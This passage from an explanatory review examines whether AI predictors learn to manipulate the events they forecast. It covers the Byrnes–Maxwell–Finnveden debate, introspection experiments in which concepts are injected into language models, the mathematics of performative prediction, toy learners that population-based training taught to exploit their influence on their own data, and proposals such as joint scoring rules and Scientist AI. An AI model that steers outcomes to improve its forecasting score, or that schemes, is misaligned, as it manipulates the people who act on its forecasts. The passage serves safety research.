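Another commenter considered removing all information about the system from its data, but doubted this would work. A company he had worked for stripped personal details from customer records to meet the European legal standard, and staff later found they could still narrow any record down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to leave the data alone and rely on his barrier between knowledge of the world and knowledge of the self. He saw building that barrier as a computer security problem. It might keep the system from observing its own operations, but it wouldn't prevent the merging that Hubinger described, because the training process finds that efficiency without the model having to inspect its own memory.

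By the time he argued with Maxwell, Byrnes no longer considered self-unawareness essential. About two weeks after proposing it, he called it "entirely unnecessary" in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019). He thought it might even make the world-model worse, since a system benefits from knowing how it came to believe something. He hoped instead to make the system safe by fixing the training data in advance, stopping all learning before anyone asks a question, and asking only about worlds without advanced AI.

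Byrnes later lost enthusiasm for purely predictive systems because he doubted they could become capable enough. He thought prediction could train a machine to produce answers that come to mind at once. For harder questions, a machine has to break the problem down, try things and abandon dead ends. Byrnes compared this to winning a video game and thought it needed reinforcement learning. He also worried that removing a machine's self-awareness would remove its ability to monitor its own thinking, which these strategies depend on.

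Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, went further and called the term "self-awareness" his first and biggest mistake. He had actually wanted to rule out any step in a computation that becomes more likely because of its anticipated effects outside the computation. He called this "4th-wall-breaking" processing, and the harmless alternative "within-universe" processing.

The new distinction is independent of the old one. Suppose a predictor's trainers also have it guess, at each moment, its own internal activity from the moment before. It may learn a good deal about itself this way, but all its processing remains within-universe as long as it only guesses these values and never alters its activity to make the next ones easier to guess. A simple robot that learns by trial and error is the reverse case. If a random movement earns it a reward, it repeats the movement because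 of what happened in the world, even though it may have no model of the world or of itself.

Byrnes hoped that a predictor trained on events that had already happened would have no reason to cross this line. He admitted that the barrier wasn't perfect, since some people who suspect that they live in a computer simulation may try to influence whoever runs it, despite having seen only the inside. A commenter then revived the argument from simplicity, that training might arrive at a scheming model because it is simple, even if scheming never improves the score. Byrnes replied that a model that couldn't plan in the real world would predict equally well and be simpler still. They agreed that they differed on whether planning might come automatically with the abilities to model the world and search through strategies, which a good predictor needs anyway. Byrnes tentatively doubted this, and neither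 of them had a measurement to settle it.

### What language models can tell about themselves

Language models have since made part of the dispute testable, but it is easy to confuse several abilities. A model might predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same records. It might interpret text about "the AI" as being about itself. Or it might use information about its own influence to choose a forecast. Only the last of these would be manipulation.

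An advantage in self-prediction wouldn't decide between Hubinger and Maxwell. The shared machinery Hubinger describes would produce such an advantage, but Maxwell had already allowed that a predictor might be able to model itself unusually easily. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models showed some ability to predict their own behaviour, estimate what they knew and recognise their own writing. Most of these studies did not examine the models' internal activity, so they did not establish how the models produced their answers.

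Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, therefore added concepts to the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models and tested whether the models could detect them. To find the pattern for a concept, he asked a model to talk about a word, recorded the activity inside the network, and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into it, asked whether it detected anything, and added the pattern for a word such as "dust" while it replied. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. Without the last condition, a model pushed towards talking about dust could infer the injection from its own reply.

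Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time on 50 randomly chosen words, with the injection at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the models in public use reported an injection in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. But the ability was fragile. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

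Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a sense of "me". He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before the reply, it answered that the word was intended. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, and not only on the text.

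Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in Qwen-32B, a model whose weights are public, and in two further models. The experimenters injected the concept only during the first turn of the conversation, so that the injection couldn't directly affect the wording of the later answer. By default, Qwen's written answers denied any injection, but the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed that it had registered one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, and concluded that they can detect that something odd has happened but can't reliably identify what. On this account, a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it likely to talk about that concept. Some of Lindsey's own results are consistent with this. Opus 4.1 reported an injection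 in 9 of 100 trials with strong random patterns, and the words it then named followed no visible order.

Training can greatly strengthen the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa lightly retrained models to detect injections. On concepts left out of the training, the models reached up to 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct identification, with no false alarms. This is evidence about what a model can learn when it is taught, but Maxwell's guess was about models without such teaching.

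The results for base models are more relevant to that guess, because these models have only learned to predict text and so most resemble the Predict-O-Matic. Lindsey found that none of them scored above zero once he subtracted false alarms from correct answers. The ability appeared only after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This fits Maxwell's expectation for plain predictors, but only weakly, because a base model may have a signal that it can't express when asked a question. The result also counts somewhat against his idea that a sense of self would need special code, since post-training is more training and doesn't add a program that finds the machine in its own world-model.

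None of this shows whether a model takes "the AI" in a text to be itself. Lindsey notes that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" simply because its trainers taught it to. Better evidence would be that descriptions of AI systems change what the model does. *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, a January 2026 post, reports such an effect that persists after post-training. But a model could produce this effect without any sense of identity, by learning how AI systems in texts behave and then acting like one. The distinction may matter little in practice, since Bunthut's machine made a description of a box come true without knowing that it was the box.

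Lindsey's experiments don't test whether a model would choose a forecast for its effects, because nothing in them depends on what the model announces. His closest test was of deliberate control. For example, when he told models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, their internal pattern for aquariums was stronger than when he told them not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. Regardless of how a model did on the injection trials, it might pick a forecast to steer a bank's depositors or never try to.

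## Does training for accuracy teach a predictor to steer events?

A predictor with no sense of self might still learn to steer events if training rewarded it, because a learner can pick up a habit without understanding why it is rewarded. Lukas Finnveden raised this in the comments on Maxwell's post. He argued that training keeps whichever model scores well, dualist or not. If a model happened to develop a way to take account of its own effects and find forecasts that come true, training would favour it.

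Maxwell replied that this could happen only if the training data captured those effects. He meant a machine trained on fixed past data, while Finnveden was imagining one that issues forecasts and learns from what happens next. Finnveden agreed that a machine trained on fixed data would probably stay dualist, because its forecasts can't change the outcomes it is scored on. Maxwell said Finnveden's version "sounds more like reinforcement learning".

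They still disagreed about training on live events. Finnveden warned that somebody might do this and think of it as ordinary learning from examples. Maxwell doubted that it would teach steering if the predictor learned by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of nudging a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its error. He said that method wouldn't "play the future forward" to discover the feedback. Finnveden answered that it wouldn't need to, because the feedback would be part of the training. Later mathematical work suggests that each was right about a different training method.

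### The best score and the honest forecast

Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast cannot influence the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. Without this assumption, "the best forecast" can mean two things.

Let S(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p when the true probability is q, with higher scores better. Once p is public, the true probability is f(p). A predictor that maximises its expected score picks the p with the highest S(p, f(p)), so it can prefer a forecast because of how publishing it changes the event's probability. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls the forecast it picks performatively optimal.

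A stop-gradient predictor improves its forecast while treating the true probability as given. It settles at a forecast p\* only if p\* gives the highest S(p, q) when q stays at f(p\*). Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. Oesterheld and colleagues show in two lines that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points:

- If f(p\*) = p\*, then q = p\*, and a proper rule makes p\* a best forecast for q.
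- If p\* is a best forecast for q = f(p\*), strict properness allows only one best forecast, which is q itself, so p\* = f(p\*).

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p that a new restaurant will survive its first year. Customers and lenders read it, and the true chance becomes f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only fixed point is 50%. Under squared error, where low is good, the expected loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

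| Announced chance of survival | True chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.154 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. Announcing certain success has an expected loss of only 0.1, even though one in ten restaurants given that forecast will fail, and announcing certain failure has the same expected loss. A predictor that maximises its expected score therefore has an equal incentive to save the restaurant or ruin it.

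This also corrects Finnveden's expectation that a trial-and-error learner would end up looking for fixed points. In this example, a learner that kept whatever scored best would end up predicting 0% or 100%, neither of which is a fixed point. Those predictions would be more extreme than the event's actual probability, but they would move that probability part of the way toward them.

The stop-gradient predictor instead moves towards 50%, closing a fifth of the remaining gap with each update. If it starts at 90%, it observes that 82% of such restaurants survive and announces 82% next, then 75.6%, then 70.5%. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. They prove that it converges if the loss function is well behaved and the world responds mildly enough to changes in the model, and that otherwise it may fail to converge.

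The conflict between score and honesty extends beyond this example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities (measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers).

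A different scoring rule can help, but only up to a point. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found proper rules that make the predictor's dishonesty arbitrarily small, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the world responds to predictions. These rules penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than errors at others, so a model trained this way might forecast badly where the penalties are small. They also proved that no proper rule can remove the problem when there are three or more outcomes.

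### Which training methods reward steering

Suppose the predictor announces 90%, and training adjusts it by the ordinary gradient, which measures how the error would change if the forecast were slightly different. This calculation treats the outcome as a fixed 1 or 0, so it leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome. On average the gradient is 2(p − f(p)), or 0.16. With the outcome held fixed, raising the forecast would increase the error, so training lowers the forecast towards 50%.

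If training instead used the gradient of the whole expected loss, including the effect of p on f(p), that gradient would be 0.6 − 1.2p, which is −0.48 at p = 0.9, and training would raise the forecast towards 100%. The two calculations use the same scoring rule, event and predictor, and differ only in the training method.

Live training therefore doesn't necessarily teach a predictor to steer events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the ordinary gradient on observed outcomes equals the stop-gradient on average, so Maxwell's claim about gradient descent holds even in the live case, which he set aside. This result doesn't rule out self-fulfilling forecasts, since Kosoy's drifting learner also reached one without comparing outcomes.

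Other methods bring the steering reward back:

- Policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning, try out forecasts and make the high-scoring ones more likely. If each forecast is scored on the event it influenced, 100% earns more than 50%, and the method reinforces it without needing a model of the reason.
- A learner that estimates the average score of every possible announcement, and then picks the highest, ends up in the same place.
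- Developers might train twenty learning algorithms and keep the one with the best live record. Even if each algorithm uses only ordinary gradients, this choice favours any that made events easier to predict.

Some researchers deliberately remove the stop-gradient. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that a stable model can have a much higher loss than the best available one, and they develop methods that minimise the loss directly, including the model's effect on the data. This makes sense for a decision-maker whose loss function captures what they want, but for an oracle scored only on accuracy, it amounts to training it to manipulate events.

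Training on historical data avoids the problem whatever the method, because f is then flat, meaning the outcome is the same whatever the model predicts. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a model trained this way may never learn to steer, since steering brings no advantage on the training data. But the training doesn't penalize a tendency to steer either, so a model that would steer if it could would score just as well on old questions as one that never would. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective on new predictions from the one its training rewarded.

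Oesterheld and colleagues also give some support to the comparison with a prediction market in Demski's parable. They show that if every trader has only a small weight in the market, the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point. A trader who can barely move the forecast earns mostly by being accurate.

### Learners that found the hidden reward

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners would exploit their influence on their own data. They built tiny environments in which a learner could improve its score either by doing the task as intended or by changing what it would face next.

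In one experiment, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is always zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero in the next round. Predicting above 0.5 raises the learner's expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round but makes the next round easier. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

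The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often made the bad prediction that raised their later scores. The scoring rule hadn't changed, and each learner still trained with ordinary gradients between replacements. More frequent replacement and larger populations both made this failure more common.

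Another environment was a prisoner's dilemma against the learner's own previous move. Defecting always gives half a point more now but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. The learner's objective counted only the present reward, so it should have defected. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each move, also produced it, even without outer selection. In three of five Q-learning runs, the learner kept cooperating in about 80 to 90% of rounds. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly encountered cooperation after cooperation, which gives 0, and defection after defection, which gives −0.5. As a result, it credited its current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

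This is directly relevant to Maxwell's argument because none of these learners had a world-model, let alone a concept of itself. Cooperation is harmless here, but a forecaster could in the same way acquire a habit of making events predictable.

The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that whichever learner arrived next collected the benefit. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations. The method didn't work well in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, in which showing an article changed both readers' interests and who kept using the service. Population-based training improved accuracy faster in that simulation, but also changed the readership faster and shifted readers' interests further. The extra shift appeared only among learners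 with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the opportunity.

These are toy systems with a deliberately planted reward for influence. They show that a change in training can expose such a reward, but they don't show how often real forecasting systems encounter one.

### How current AI forecasters learn

Many recent AI forecasters learn by reinforcement learning, the category Maxwell put Finnveden's scenario in. But most train on questions that have already resolved, so their forecasts can't affect the answers.

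In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 resolved events from the betting site Polymarket. For each of several dates before an event's outcome was known, the model searched news articles published by then and gave probabilities. Its reward was the negative of its squared error, with small penalties for badly formatted answers. On later events, its error fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 questions, plus 2,000 resolved ones from the forecasting site Metaculus, and rewarded both correct answers and good probabilities.

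In such systems, the training method would reward steering if it were possible, but the training data consist of past events, which the model can't affect. Ye and colleagues prove that their method rewards honest probabilities, assuming that the model's reports and the outcome are independent given the evidence. This assumption holds for replayed events, but it could fail for live ones if people acted on the model's forecasts.

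In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do train models on live events. Every evening, their system gives a model questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and gives a probability. The next evening, the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. The forecasts of all three models improved over successive rounds.

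This is very close to the training loop Finnveden described, except that nobody in it acts on the forecasts, and no forecast can change the temperature in Dallas. If investors or voters consulted the forecaster, its forecasts could change the outcomes it was trained on. There are also good reasons, unrelated to steering, to move to live events. Han and colleagues point out that the answers can't leak into the training data, and that a model can keep learning as the world changes.

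Even then, the way Ye and colleagues compare forecasts would weaken the reward for steering. Their method draws several forecasts for the same question, scores them against the same outcome, and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The part of squared error that comes from the event's own unpredictability is the same for every forecast in the group, so subtracting the average cancels it. In the bank example, the method would therefore no longer favour a nearly certain run over a slightly uncertain calm. However, a forecast that people acted on could still beat its rivals by pulling the event towards itself.

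### Competition and disinterest

Rubi Hudson's proposal in *Joint Scoring Rules* relies on a similar cancellation. Two or more predictors forecast the results of each available action, a decision-maker chooses an action, and each predictor's score depends on how much more accurate it was than its rivals. In this zero-sum contest, if the predictors are equally well informed, an action with predictable results is easy for all of them to forecast, so a predictor gains nothing by misreporting to steer the decision-maker towards it.

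Hudson proves that predictors in such a zero-sum contest have no incentive to influence which action people take, that a decision-maker can use this to obtain honest forecasts, and that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to steer, even where the environment rewarded steering. Models that already steered also unlearned it faster and more thoroughly with zero-sum training than with only the reward removed.

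Forecasting each action separately removes the predictor's incentive to influence which action is chosen, but the forecast can still influence the outcome if announcing it changes what an action leads to. The scheme therefore fits a minister choosing between three policies better than a restaurant whose success depends on thousands of readers.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that aims to keep the reward for steering out of training. Training may depend only on a fixed dataset and the predictor's initial assumptions, not on what happened after anyone used its forecasts. This rules out choosing between saved versions of the model by their accuracy in use, the kind of outer selection that caused problems in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Later events may enter the dataset for a new training run,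 but only as ordinary observations.

The July 2026 version answers the objection that forecasts can change what they forecast. The predictor treats each possible announcement as an outside intervention on the world and estimates what would follow. For the restaurant, it would estimate that announcing 100% leads to a 90% chance of survival and announcing 50% leads to a 50% chance. In effect, it reports f and leaves the choice of announcement to the program outside it. If no announced probability matches the probability that would result, that program can pick one that comes close.

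Bengio and colleagues also consider whether training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They bound the probability by multiplying two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and the other is the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a million. They argue that both quantities are small because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and training does not reward those answers for their effects. They have not measured either quantity for a real system. The guarantee covers only a single predictor and excludes harm from honest mistakes.

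The ban on selection may be hard to keep in practice. If a company compares two models' live forecasting records and builds its next product on the better one, it has restored the outer loop, even if every training run followed the rules.

Jobst Heitzig, who proposed set-valued answers in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, sees his work as complementing this design but objects to leaving any choice between fixed points. In his example, a startup's chance of success has fixed points at 10%, 80% and 90%, and an oracle that announces any one of them makes a decision about the founder's future that it wasn't asked to make. His rule removes that choice, but the answer can be too wide to be useful. The version that treats all the fixed points alike reports "10% to 90%". A narrower version starts from what would happen if the oracle gave no answer, and in this example its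 range leaves out both 80% and 90%.

Heitzig also leaves open how a predictor could learn f for announcements that nobody has made, since it only sees what happens after the announcement it actually makes. If the newspaper has always given new restaurants about a 50% chance, its records contain no direct evidence of what would happen if it announced 90%. To find out, it would have to publish forecasts it doesn't believe and see which restaurants survive.
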